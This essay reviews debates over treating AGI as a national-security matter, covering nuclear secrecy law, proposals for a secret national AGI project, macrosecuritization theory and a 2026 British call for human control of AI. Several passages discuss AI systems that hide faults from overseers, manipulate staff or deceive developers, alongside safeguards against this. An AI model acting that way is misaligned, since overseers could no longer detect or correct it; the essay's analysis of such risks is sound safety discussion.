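Los Alamos, the town where scientists designed the atomic bomb, was not on any map. AI Frontiers describes families arriving by train under code names and scientists receiving cover stories. People put up with a lot in wartime because they expect it to end, but much of the secrecy about the bomb continued after the war.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains how Congress made nuclear secrecy last. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of nuclear weapons from the military to a civilian commission and put sensitive nuclear information in a special category called *restricted data*. Other information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born secret". Anything that fits the legal definition, such as a new method of making atomic weapons, is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person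 is a professor who has never worked for the government.

Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 to help industry develop nuclear power, and officials have declassified a good deal since. But born secrecy is still law after 80 years, and courts have hardly tested it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on born secrecy.

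Mark and Scher regard the Act as a ready precedent for AI. They want to keep dangerous methods away from malicious actors and to restrain the development of AI that nobody can control, so fear of AGI can itself be a reason for secrecy. But they see serious legal obstacles. No existing law lets an agency classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass one. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too. Courts let the government block publication in advance only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated such damage. The break-ins of 2026 would give government lawyers more evidence, but still far less than they had about the bomb.

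A national project would avoid most of these obstacles. The government can already classify work that its employees and contractors do for it, and people who accept a clearance promise to keep secrets as a condition of the job. Once a few hundred leading researchers joined the project, they would be bound by rules that a court might refuse to impose on them at a university or a start-up. Classification is the best-supported step in the critics' sequence because it follows almost directly from the secure site that Aschenbrenner proposes.

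### The scientists who wanted international control

The effect of secrecy on dissent is harder to establish, but the history of the atomic bomb gives some evidence. Scientists inside the Manhattan Project could take their objections only to people who already knew about it. In 1945 the government set up an Interim Committee to advise the president on atomic energy, and a panel of four physicists to advise the committee. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that officials created the panel partly to appease scientists who feared American first use of the bomb and an arms race with the Soviet Union. The four physicists were not full members of the committee, and their recommendations were not binding. They supported using the bomb against Japan, but many of their colleagues disagreed in two appeals, the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. The public could read neither before the bombs fell, because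 the project was secret.

After the war the scientists could campaign openly, and some wanted an international body to control atomic energy so that no state would have the bomb to itself. Futerman points out that they started late, when most had already lost access to the people in charge, and that supporters of national control easily outmanoeuvred them. The 1946 Act gave civilians control of the weapons but kept the weapons and the secrets in American hands. The 1954 law barred the exchange of restricted data with other countries, with some exceptions, until enforceable international safeguards existed. Negotiating such safeguards would probably have required discussing some of that data first.

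Secrecy was only one reason the scientists failed. Nathan Sears, whose research on past threats to humanity Futerman relies on, puts much of the blame on rivalry between the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union might have rejected international control even after a fully informed debate. The history supports the narrower claim that, until the government had decided to use the bomb, classification kept the scientists' objections from nearly everyone who could have acted on them.

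### Too few people to check the system

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* applies a similar worry to AI. It predicts that the first AGI will be kept closely secret for some months. It estimates that companies already take three to nine months to announce a new frontier capability, and it expects an AGI project to wait longer, for fear that the public would object and rivals would speed up. Meanwhile, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously.

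Such a small group might be enough if every fault in an AI system were easy to see, because engineers could correct each one as it appeared. But a system with the wrong goals may also try to stop people from noticing or correcting them. If it is more capable than the people checking it and already has access to important computers, a single fault that it hides could be catastrophic. Nobody can yet calculate what goals a training run will produce, so an AGI project would also settle arguments about safety with more guesswork than the Manhattan Project did. When some of that project's physicists feared that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, they could do calculations and conclude that it was safe.

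The project could invite outside experts to help, but it would probably invite few because each might leak. Telling the president would not necessarily solve the problem. If the president first hears from the project's leaders that they are keeping a dangerous technology out of Chinese hands, the president may regard an employee who later goes to the press as a traitor.

Private companies keep secrets too, but a national project would differ mainly in what happens to people who speak up. A company researcher who resigns in protest and gives interviews risks a lawsuit, while one who describes classified work can go to prison. A government project would have some overseers that companies lack, including congressional committees that can hear secrets. But the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for such oversight, because its leaders hid it from most of Congress, partly out of fear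 that Congress would cut off the money.

The same few people would also control the finished system. Katzke and Futerman start from the advocates' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies. If so, it would give the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders. For a superintelligence to do the same, it would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Deciding what those principles are and how to build them in takes time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

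Aschenbrenner's proposal that the Senate confirm the key officials addresses only part of this problem. Senators would vote on each official once, probably before the most important decisions came up. Katzke and Futerman's argument, however, assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If it doesn't, a coup becomes less of a worry, and so does losing the race to China.

### What secrecy protects

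Secrecy also has benefits. A stolen model could help whoever took it build weapons or attack computers, and nobody could recover it. Even most critics of a national project want to keep the weights secure. Futerman supports better computer security and limits on the spread of weights, but thinks governments can introduce both through ordinary politics.

The early history of the bomb shows that keeping a few specific findings secret can be valuable and does not require a closed town. Before the Manhattan Project, Szilard and other physicists agreed among themselves to withhold results that might help Germany. Mark and Scher recount that one of these results showed graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

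The Manhattan Project's much larger secrecy effort was less successful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* quotes a 1944 internal history in which officials still believed they had kept foreign spies from getting any substantial amount of information. They were wrong, and the project had more than 1,500 leaks. Securing an AGI project could be harder still. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on 12 months of work and more than 100 interviews with specialists, from special forces operators to constitutional lawyers, warns that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy.

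*Training AGI in Secret* recommends that the developer keep the weights locked up but publish its best internal test results and a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use, and employees could criticize the safety case in public. The essay estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking the system.

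Rivals would learn some things sooner, but the essay argues that Chinese intelligence would probably find out most of them anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is convincing for test results, which reveal what a model can do but very little about how to build one. It is less convincing for safety cases, because one detailed enough for outsiders to check may have to describe how the developer trained the model. A rival could use that information, and Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of training methods as much as the theft of weights.

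### When winning becomes the measure of success

Critics also argue that a race weakens the incentive to test for safety. In a race, a three-month safety test uses up three months of the lead. The delay is certain, but the danger the test might reveal is hypothetical, so the person who proposes it usually has a harder time persuading colleagues. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. They quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's promise to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers to winning. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects that without strong safeguards a national project would favour staff who make less cautious assessments.

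Project leaders can also be mistaken about how close the race is. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger today because, in their judgment, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That judgment is uncertain, and a secret programme might not be visible from outside. But if the people who assess China's progress also depend on the project for their budgets, they have a reason to make China look closer to superintelligence than it is.

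AI companies also race one another, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer is overtaking it. A single national project could set one threshold for stopping and would have no domestic competitor. It might be safer than the present competition between companies if its leaders believed they were well ahead of China. It would probably be no safer if they believed they were level, and outsiders would then find it harder to see how the project was compromising on safety.

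### Why a pause or a joint project would lose support

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes another way for governments to limit AGI, through hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Developers would have to account for their computation, and governments would enforce the caps through the few companies that supply specialized chips. Congress could pass American caps as ordinary legislation and seek matching ones abroad. But an administration would find it hard to ask Congress for these caps just after telling it that survival depends on building the biggest possible computing cluster.

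A joint international project also has a problem because the obvious partner is the country the government has described as the threat. Futerman doubts that states would trust each other enough to build AGI together once they saw it as a race for survival. He also thinks that Aschenbrenner reasons in a circle, rejecting a pause because AGI is a matter of national security and then supporting the national security approach because a pause is not the way. This is a fair criticism of how briefly Aschenbrenner deals with the alternatives, but it leaves out Aschenbrenner's separate argument that either side could quickly break out of a treaty, which does not depend on how AGI is described.

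The critics go too far if they mean a national project would make restraint impossible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that an American project would probably alarm other countries, but adds that a halt might then be easier to arrange because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. If the people running the project decided their strategy was too dangerous, they could even switch to designing technology to enforce a halt. People can also treat superintelligence as a security matter and still favour working with rivals, as Fortune (2025) reported that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do.

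Rivals have also cooperated on limits to weapons they were competing to build. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods of verifying a treaty on underground nuclear tests. But this was 43 years after the first atomic bomb, and Aschenbrenner expects AGI to turn into superintelligence within a few years. Treating AGI as an emergency may only postpone cooperation, but cooperation could then come too late.

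### The paradox of the lead

Aschenbrenner's best answer to people who fear losing control of AI is that a large lead would leave time for safety work. Futerman thinks the politics of the project would stop anyone from using that time. To build the lead, the government has to persuade people that the nation may not survive unless it moves as fast as possible, and then, once it has the lead, persuade the same people that the nation can safely wait.

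Suppose the project is 18 months ahead of China when its safety team asks for six months to study a worrying result. The system is now close to superintelligence, so finishing first looks more valuable than ever. Nobody knows exactly how far behind China is, and a spy may have shortened the gap without anyone noticing. The officials who must approve the delay have spent years telling Congress that every month counts. People who doubt the deadline are probably outside the project, and they do not know that anyone has asked for a pause.

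Futerman uses historical cases to argue that security establishments often keep racing after the reason for the race has gone. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed. During the Cold War, American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. In both cases the United States was well ahead and did not slow down. Neither case is a perfect parallel, because American leaders did not think their own weapons might escape their control. If the staff of an AGI project had seen an AI system deceive them, the project would have a reason to stop that the bomb-makers did not have.

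The paradox is also weaker for short pauses than for long ones. An air force can ground a fleet of fighters after a crash without anyone concluding that the country no longer needs fighters. Similarly, a national AGI project could stop for a few weeks to repair a fault, and its leaders could present the repair as part of winning. But if the project paused for a year or more with no date for starting again, few people would still believe that survival depended on speed, and the project would have to give up the claim that had justified its powers. The paradox is therefore more serious the harder AI is to control. If six months are enough to solve the control problem, as Aschenbrenner hopes, a well-run project might be able to pause that long without giving up its claim.

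### A project designed to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most detailed attempt to design such a project. She assumes that the government has already decided to centralize AGI development and asks how to make the result less dangerous. Her first priority is to keep assessing the difficulty of *alignment*, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It is evidence that alignment is hard if deception and similar faults persist as models grow, but it may be easier than people feared if methods for reducing those faults keep working on bigger models. She thinks the project should track such signs from the start and keep the option of giving up the race if it won't solve alignment in time.

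Her first safeguards are meant to keep the leadership informed. Technical teams would report to it at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the matter to a panel and remain anonymous by sending someone to speak for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power, has a similar procedure.

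Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run, much as any Toyota assembly worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The request would go to a designated colleague who had no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the decision within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Saboteurs could abuse this power, but the need for approval would limit the damage.

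The final decision would belong to a civilian board of technical experts. Unlike the four physicists of 1945, its members would have binding authority under a law passed by Congress. The developers would have to present a safety case before training a large model, before using it inside the project and before giving it access to more systems. They could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A separate team would estimate the risk at each of these points, and specialist auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety work.

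Other parts of the design deal with foreign rivals. An office with no role in building AGI would track China's progress, so that nobody could exaggerate it to justify going faster. The office would also plan for an American pause, in which the United States would tell China it had stopped, offer evidence of the danger if possible, and propose a treaty. A team at a national laboratory would develop ways to verify such a treaty. It could work outside the secure site with lighter clearances, which would help it collaborate with other countries.

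These features would not address the survival claim, since Hastings-Woodhouse takes the project as given. They would also leave the project classified, although the dissent procedure would protect people who raise concerns inside it. Legislators and the public would get a little more information than they did during the Manhattan Project. For example, if the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and report to Congress twice a year, and the Pentagon would have to publish the reports with the secret parts removed. But outside researchers could not examine the models, and the board members would presumably need security clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves the danger of concentrated power largely outside the scope of her proposal, so it does not answer Katzke and Futerman's argument.

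The design is much better at keeping safety work from counting as delay, and at keeping a pause or a treaty possible. It also partially solves the paradox of the lead by making stopping the default. The project would wait unless the developers persuaded a supermajority of the board that the next stage was safe, so the safety team would not have to persuade the president that the emergency was over. Such a delay would be a routine result of the rules and would not require anyone to make a public argument about China.

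Such rules can weaken under pressure, however. Hastings-Woodhouse admits fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the board accepts, even if the board is supposed to judge only technical safety. She also thinks nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she believes it should. The board would then be holding up a project that Congress had funded because it was supposedly too urgent to wait, and Congress could revoke the board's powers.

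Congress would be writing the law that set up the project when the claim that national survival was at stake was most persuasive. The people making that claim would have little reason to want a board that could stop them. But they might need votes from legislators who doubted the claim, and those legislators could demand such a board in return.

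## Threat to the nation or threat to humanity

Futerman accepts the language of survival but thinks Aschenbrenner applies it to the wrong thing. A government that fears a rival will build AGI as fast as it can, but if governments fear AGI itself, they have a reason to hold back together. He therefore wants them to treat AGI as a threat to all of humanity. He thinks that this, if it worked, would probably be safer in the long run than ordinary politics. His historical evidence comes from Nathan Sears, a Canadian international relations scholar who studied why powerful states so rarely act on dangers that threaten everyone.

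### Security above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School at first concentrated on states and similar groups. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver explain in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) that such groups easily come to see one another as threats, and each has an audience to persuade. An audience for threats to the whole world is much harder to find, since humanity has no parliament or head of government. But Buzan and Wæver thought the school had overlooked a good deal between the state and the whole world, and they used the concept of macrosecuritization to study it.

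In macrosecuritization the referent object is larger than a state, but it need not be humanity. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori, 2024) examines the four examples that scholars usually give: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The Cold War and the war on terror each divided the world into two sides, even though they were framed in universal terms. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change have tried to unite the world against a common danger.

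A successful macrosecuritization can also make older quarrels matter less. France and West Germany were in the same alliance ten years after the Second World War because both feared the Soviet Union more than each other. Futerman hopes that a shared fear of AGI could do something similar for the United States and China. This is difficult because AGI, unlike the Soviet army, does not yet exist.

### Why great powers fail to act

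Sears defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023). He died in a fire in Montreal the following March, aged 35, before he could turn it into a book. The thesis, which Futerman cites as Sears (2023), is about what Sears called *macrosecuritization failure*. He defined this as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states fail to respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

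In his thesis abstract, reprinted in the obituary *Nathan A Sears (1987–2023)*, Sears argues that the great powers decide what happens because no world authority can speak or act for humanity. They hear two competing accounts of the danger, one in which humanity must protect itself and one in which the nation must. The great powers may agree to act if the first account prevails, but if the second does, they put national power first and fear "the Other" more than the common threat. Sears thought three conditions determine which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each account's promoters have over their governments, and what political leaders believe about the danger.

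In a separate paper, Sears asked which states could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He assessed eight leading states and found that only China, Russia and the United States could. In his theory, these three states are the audience that anyone speaking for humanity has to persuade.

The thesis covers ten attempts to do so.

| Threat or proposal | Outcome | Studied in depth |
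|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Yes, 1942–46 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Success | No |
| Biological weapons | Success | Yes, 1968–72 |
| Ozone hole | Success | No |
| Nuclear winter | Success | No |
| Global warming | Failure | No |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | Yes, from 2014 |
| Climate emergency | Failure | No |
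| Biodiversity loss | Failure | No |

Futerman regards some of the four successes as only partial. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher who knew him, counts a case as a success if the great powers came to agree that the issue was an existential threat and called for extraordinary action. Sears finished the thesis before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his verdict of "failure" on AI is provisional and covers only the first eight years of a process that is still going on.

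### The bomb and the ozone layer

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls Baruch's plan revolutionary. Under it, an international authority would control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country, from the uranium mines onwards, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch was making a securitizing move on behalf of humanity while representing the only country that had the weapon.

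The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and would not give up its own programme while the Americans had a monopoly. American officials saw less and less need to compromise. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, argued that the Soviets would need another ten to twenty years to build a bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes treated the bomb as a trump card in talks with Stalin. Even Baruch came to think America could insist on its own terms: "After all, we've got it and they haven't". The plan faded within months, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

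Governments handled the ozone hole much better. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The main cause of the thinning was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the agreement, as every other member of the United Nations eventually did. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

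This contrast fits Sears's explanation, since scientists described a danger to everyone and no rival state was to blame for it. But the cases also differ in ways that have little to do with language. Unlike the bomb, CFCs were not seen as a way to win a war, and they could be replaced. DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes.

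The Montreal agreement is also an odd example of securitization because, although fear may have motivated the negotiators, little of what they agreed to was extraordinary. Governments ratified the treaty in the usual way, its schedules are published, and richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply.

### Counting words in Aschenbrenner's essays

Futerman argues that *Situational Awareness* promotes the kind of account that Sears identified as a cause of the failures. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly refers to the risk AGI poses to the human species, while three describe an "existential race" with China. In Futerman's view, Aschenbrenner comes closest to making humanity the referent object in a line near the end about a duty to the free world and all of humanity, where the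 free world comes first.

The counts are a fair measure of emphasis, and they make it hard to claim that Aschenbrenner wrote mainly about a danger to the species and mentioned China in passing. But the essays run to more than 150 pages, so "national security" appears about once every five pages, which may not be unusual for a work on military technology. Futerman gives no figures for comparable writing. Counts can also miss long discussions of human extinction that don't use the word "humanity", and some uses of "national security" may only name a part of the government. The figures for "existential" depend on Futerman's judgment about what each sentence means, and with only seven uses, one or two different judgments would noticeably change the result.

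Above all, a count cannot show how the parts of an argument fit together. Aschenbrenner wants an American lead partly to gain time to make superintelligence safe. A reader could accept that AGI threatens everyone and still agree with him that an American lead is the best protection. To answer that reader, Futerman has to show that the lead would not bring safety, and whether it would is a question about politics and engineering.

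Futerman's better evidence is the structure of the essays. Aschenbrenner sums up his "AGI realism" in three principles. Two are that superintelligence is a national security issue and that America should lead. Only the third, a warning against mishandling its development, has much to do with a shared danger. In the scenario he fears most, a foreign state steals an advanced model. He treats that state as the threat, even though the model could be dangerous in anyone's hands.

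Futerman grants that Aschenbrenner is trying to protect the free world rather than a single nation, and that he probably believes this would protect everybody. In Buzan and Wæver's terms, this could even count as macrosecuritization, since the free world is larger than any state. But Futerman compares this thinking to the Cold War, when people on both sides thought they were improving the world for everyone and spent much of their effort arming against each other.

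Futerman also thinks writers like Aschenbrenner can affect which account prevails, because experts have done so before. Scientists helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole. On the other side, the physicist Edward Teller helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debate over missile defence in the 1980s. Aschenbrenner compares his own circle to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Futerman finds this a strange ambition, because Szilard and Oppenheimer came to regret their part in the bomb.

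### Does the conclusion follow from the definition?

In his 2024 reply, Futerman wrote that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. A reader objected that definitions cannot prove facts about the world. Futerman admitted that he had put the point badly. He also called the definition "quite slippery", because he could imagine states acting effectively even though macrosecuritization had failed. But he defended the inference on the grounds that failure includes an inadequate response to the danger, so if history shows that national framing leads to failure, it also shows that it leads to an inadequate response.

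That inference is valid, but it depends entirely on how a researcher decides which account prevailed. American leaders used both framings in 1946. A historian who knows that the Baruch Plan failed will naturally treat the talk of trump cards as what mattered. If the plan had succeeded, the same historian could have quoted Baruch's speech as proof that the humanity framing had prevailed. When the outcome determines the classification in this way, the national framing is little more than another name for the failure it is supposed to explain. A fairer test would have people classify the speeches and memoranda from before each decision without knowing the outcome. This would be nearly impossible for the atomic bomb, which everyone has heard of, but it might work for less famous negotiations.

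Success is just as hard to define. Biological weapons are the clearest example. The great powers agreed on a convention banning them in 1972, which is a success if the standard is agreement. But the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, so Belfield doubts that the case belongs among the successes. It looks more like a failure under Sears's definition, which requires a response sufficient to reduce the danger. The case is also one of only three that Sears studied in depth.

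Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, whereas Sears counted nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as successes. They also look for a different cause of failure, in ideas about time. Anyone who warns of human extinction is asking people to believe that humanity's time could run out, an obstacle they think has received too little attention.

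### Rivalry and the price of restraint

Even if the coding is right, ten cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons or their effects, and two concern climate change. Reclassifying a single case changes the result noticeably.

A larger problem is that rivalry could cause both the national framing and the failure to agree on limits. Two states that already distrust each other will describe a new weapon as a threat from the other side and will struggle to agree on limiting it. Changing the language would then do little good. Sears's own theory allows for this, since he thought an unstable balance of power was one of the conditions that favoured the national framing.

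Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, though. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention, and both cases count as successes. Something else must have differed between the successes and the failures. It may have been the way leaders described the danger, as Sears thought, but it may also have been how much the great powers had to give up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while barring other members from acquiring them. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them when it already had nuclear ones.

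Belfield suggests another case that Sears might have included, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, largely for national security, because each feared that a good shield would let the other strike first. This counts against the idea that national framing always leads to failure. It also supports Futerman's suggestion that rival states might agree not to build a superintelligence that could defeat nuclear deterrence, since trying to build one could provoke a war.

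China's record on nuclear weapons also suggests that a great power can support limits on a technology without accepting that humanity's survival depends on them. Vuori searched the statements of Chinese leaders, official doctrine and nuclear diplomacy for arguments that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity or civilization, and found none. Yet China opposes nuclear weapons in principle, calls for their abolition and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

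States would seem to give up a lot by forgoing AGI. If Aschenbrenner is right about its military value, AGI resembles the bomb much more than it resembles CFCs. Futerman still gives several reasons for hope. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no state would have to surrender a weapon it already owned, which was the obstacle in 1946. A ban on AGI would affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels. The leading AI companies have also publicly acknowledged that their products might cause human extinction, so they would struggle to deny the danger as oil companies did. The first reason is the most persuasive. The second has weakened since 2024 because the companies have invested so much that a halt would now be very expensive.

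Time may also be short. Futerman sympathizes with this worry, but notes that governments drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year, and that a temporary pause could give them longer. However, governments did not reach an agreement on the Baruch Plan in that year.

The choice between nation and humanity may be less stark than Sears's two accounts suggest. Lewis-Jones (2025), writing about nuclear risk in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, distinguishes the survival of humanity from national security but observes that the two are often intertwined. A state that ignores a danger to all of civilization has failed to protect itself. An American president could therefore oppose a race to AGI solely to protect Americans, on the grounds that an uncontrollable system would kill them too. The nation would still be the referent object, but the threat would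 be AI, and China could be a partner. Futerman comes close to saying this when he makes an exception for governments that see AGI itself as the threat. Whether a government fears AI or a rival state may matter more than whom it wants to protect.

### Who speaks for humanity?

In a 2020 article, Sears also proposed a policy framework called "existential security", with humanity as its referent object. In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry welcomed the framework as one of the first serious attempts to connect security theory with the study of human extinction, but asked whether it would protect people or give more power to those who already have it.

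The word "humanity" suggests a single group with a single interest, although some people create far more of the danger than others and some are far more exposed to it. Past rulers have also excluded whole peoples from humanity by classing them as savages. Whoever gets to say what humanity needs therefore gains a good deal of authority over people. Sears came to share some of this concern. Belfield quotes him asking who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitting that his own work had obscured differences.

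Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, whereas a risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm one day. Governments can respond to a threat and then stop. If they treat every extinction risk as a security matter, they have to guard against anything that might make a catastrophe possible, with no obvious place to stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilization. Hobson and Corry think this hypothesis leads to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing.

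They also doubt that security language can simply be extended from the nation to the planet. Governments developed it around the sovereign state, with its enemies and emergency powers. Applying it to the whole world may bring in the idea of a world state without defending it. They fear that, in practice, a "global security elite" would act within the existing hierarchy of states and present its own interests as those of humanity.

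The article is short and mostly raises questions. It accepts that existential security might bring about collective measures that the world needs, and it mentions violence in the name of humanity and civilization without examining particular cases in detail. Vuori gives the example of China, which after the attacks of September 2001 adopted the language of the global war on terror for unrest in Xinjiang that it had previously treated as separatism and counter-revolution. Its measures there eventually included internment camps. Vuori notes more generally that macrosecuritization often hides who is making the claim, so that a particular state's demands look like everybody's.

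A global limit on AGI would raise similar problems. Somebody would have to inspect data centres, decide which systems were too dangerous and punish states that refused to comply. If the countries with the most advanced AI kept their existing models and forbade others to catch up, other states could reasonably suspect that the appeal to "humanity" served American and Chinese interests. That is a strong reason to give other states a say in any agreement but a weaker reason to reject one, because a race to AGI would also leave most people in the hands of a few governments and companies that had not consulted them.

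### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the parliamentary Liaison Committee that nations must urgently agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His office published the proposal the same day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The referent object is human control over AI, and by implication humanity. Burnham also spoke of elected governments serving the public, and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) summarized his aim as keeping AI working for humanity's benefit. A word count like Futerman's would miss most of this, because the official announcement does not contain "humanity", "existential" or "national security".

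Burnham presents AI itself as the threat, specifically *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better ones without human direction. He called this a "dangerous tipping point", and according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he said it had come a lot closer in recent months. He did not name China or any other state as the enemy. His evidence was conversations with the heads of AI companies and a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The Straits Times reports that the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham has the authority of office that securitization theorists look for, and his argument includes a point of no return and a way out. But he stopped short of saying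 that humanity might not survive, which makes this a milder securitizing move than the one Sanders made two days later.

His measures are milder still. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
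- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a ban on superintelligence or a pause. He also did not propose secrecy, and had asked the institute to publish its letter to him.

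The announcement also addressed threats to Britain itself. Investigators were still examining a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and for defences against attack. This national focus is compatible with the international plan and gives British voters a more familiar reason to support that plan.

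Vuori describes macrosecuritization by a state as a bid for major-power status, which can harm the state whether or not it succeeds. Britain would gain influence if its own institute helped to write the standards, as Hobson and Corry might point out, but it cannot impose them. China, Russia and the United States, the three states that Sears thought capable of destroying humanity, all belong to the G20, so Burnham has at least chosen the right audience. By Sears's definition, though, the three would have to reduce the danger as well as sign, and the four guardrails are vague enough for all of them to accept without changing what their developers do.

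## The case for keeping AI in ordinary politics

Aschenbrenner and Futerman disagree about what AGI endangers, but both want governments to treat it as a matter of survival. Other writers would rather not declare an emergency on behalf of the nation or of humanity. They think legislatures, regulators and courts can deal with AI, and some suspect that constant talk of an emergency is helping to bring one about. Some of these writers want strict new rules for AI companies, while others want the government to do as little as possible.

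### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Anton Leicht's March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* responded to *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the week before. He focused less on the paper's plan for deterring rivals than on an assumption it shared with *Situational Awareness*, that security agencies would inevitably take a leading role in AI. He complained that policy work was drifting from the question of whether to securitize AI to how best to do it.

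Leicht admits that "securitization" is a fuzzy term and uses it for a spectrum of state involvement, with the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers at one end, energy production in the middle, and computers and the internet near the other end. In his sense, AI becomes more securitized whenever its development, or decisions about it, move from civilian and commercial circles to the national security world. This is looser than the Copenhagen School's use, which requires an audience to accept a claim about survival. An aircraft carrier is thoroughly securitized on Leicht's scale, but Congress debates its cost in the ordinary budget. Sanders's speech was a securitizing move in the Copenhagen sense, but it would have given the Pentagon nothing. Leicht's evidence is therefore about who runs AI, and it bears only indirectly on whether anyone has accepted that there is an emergency.

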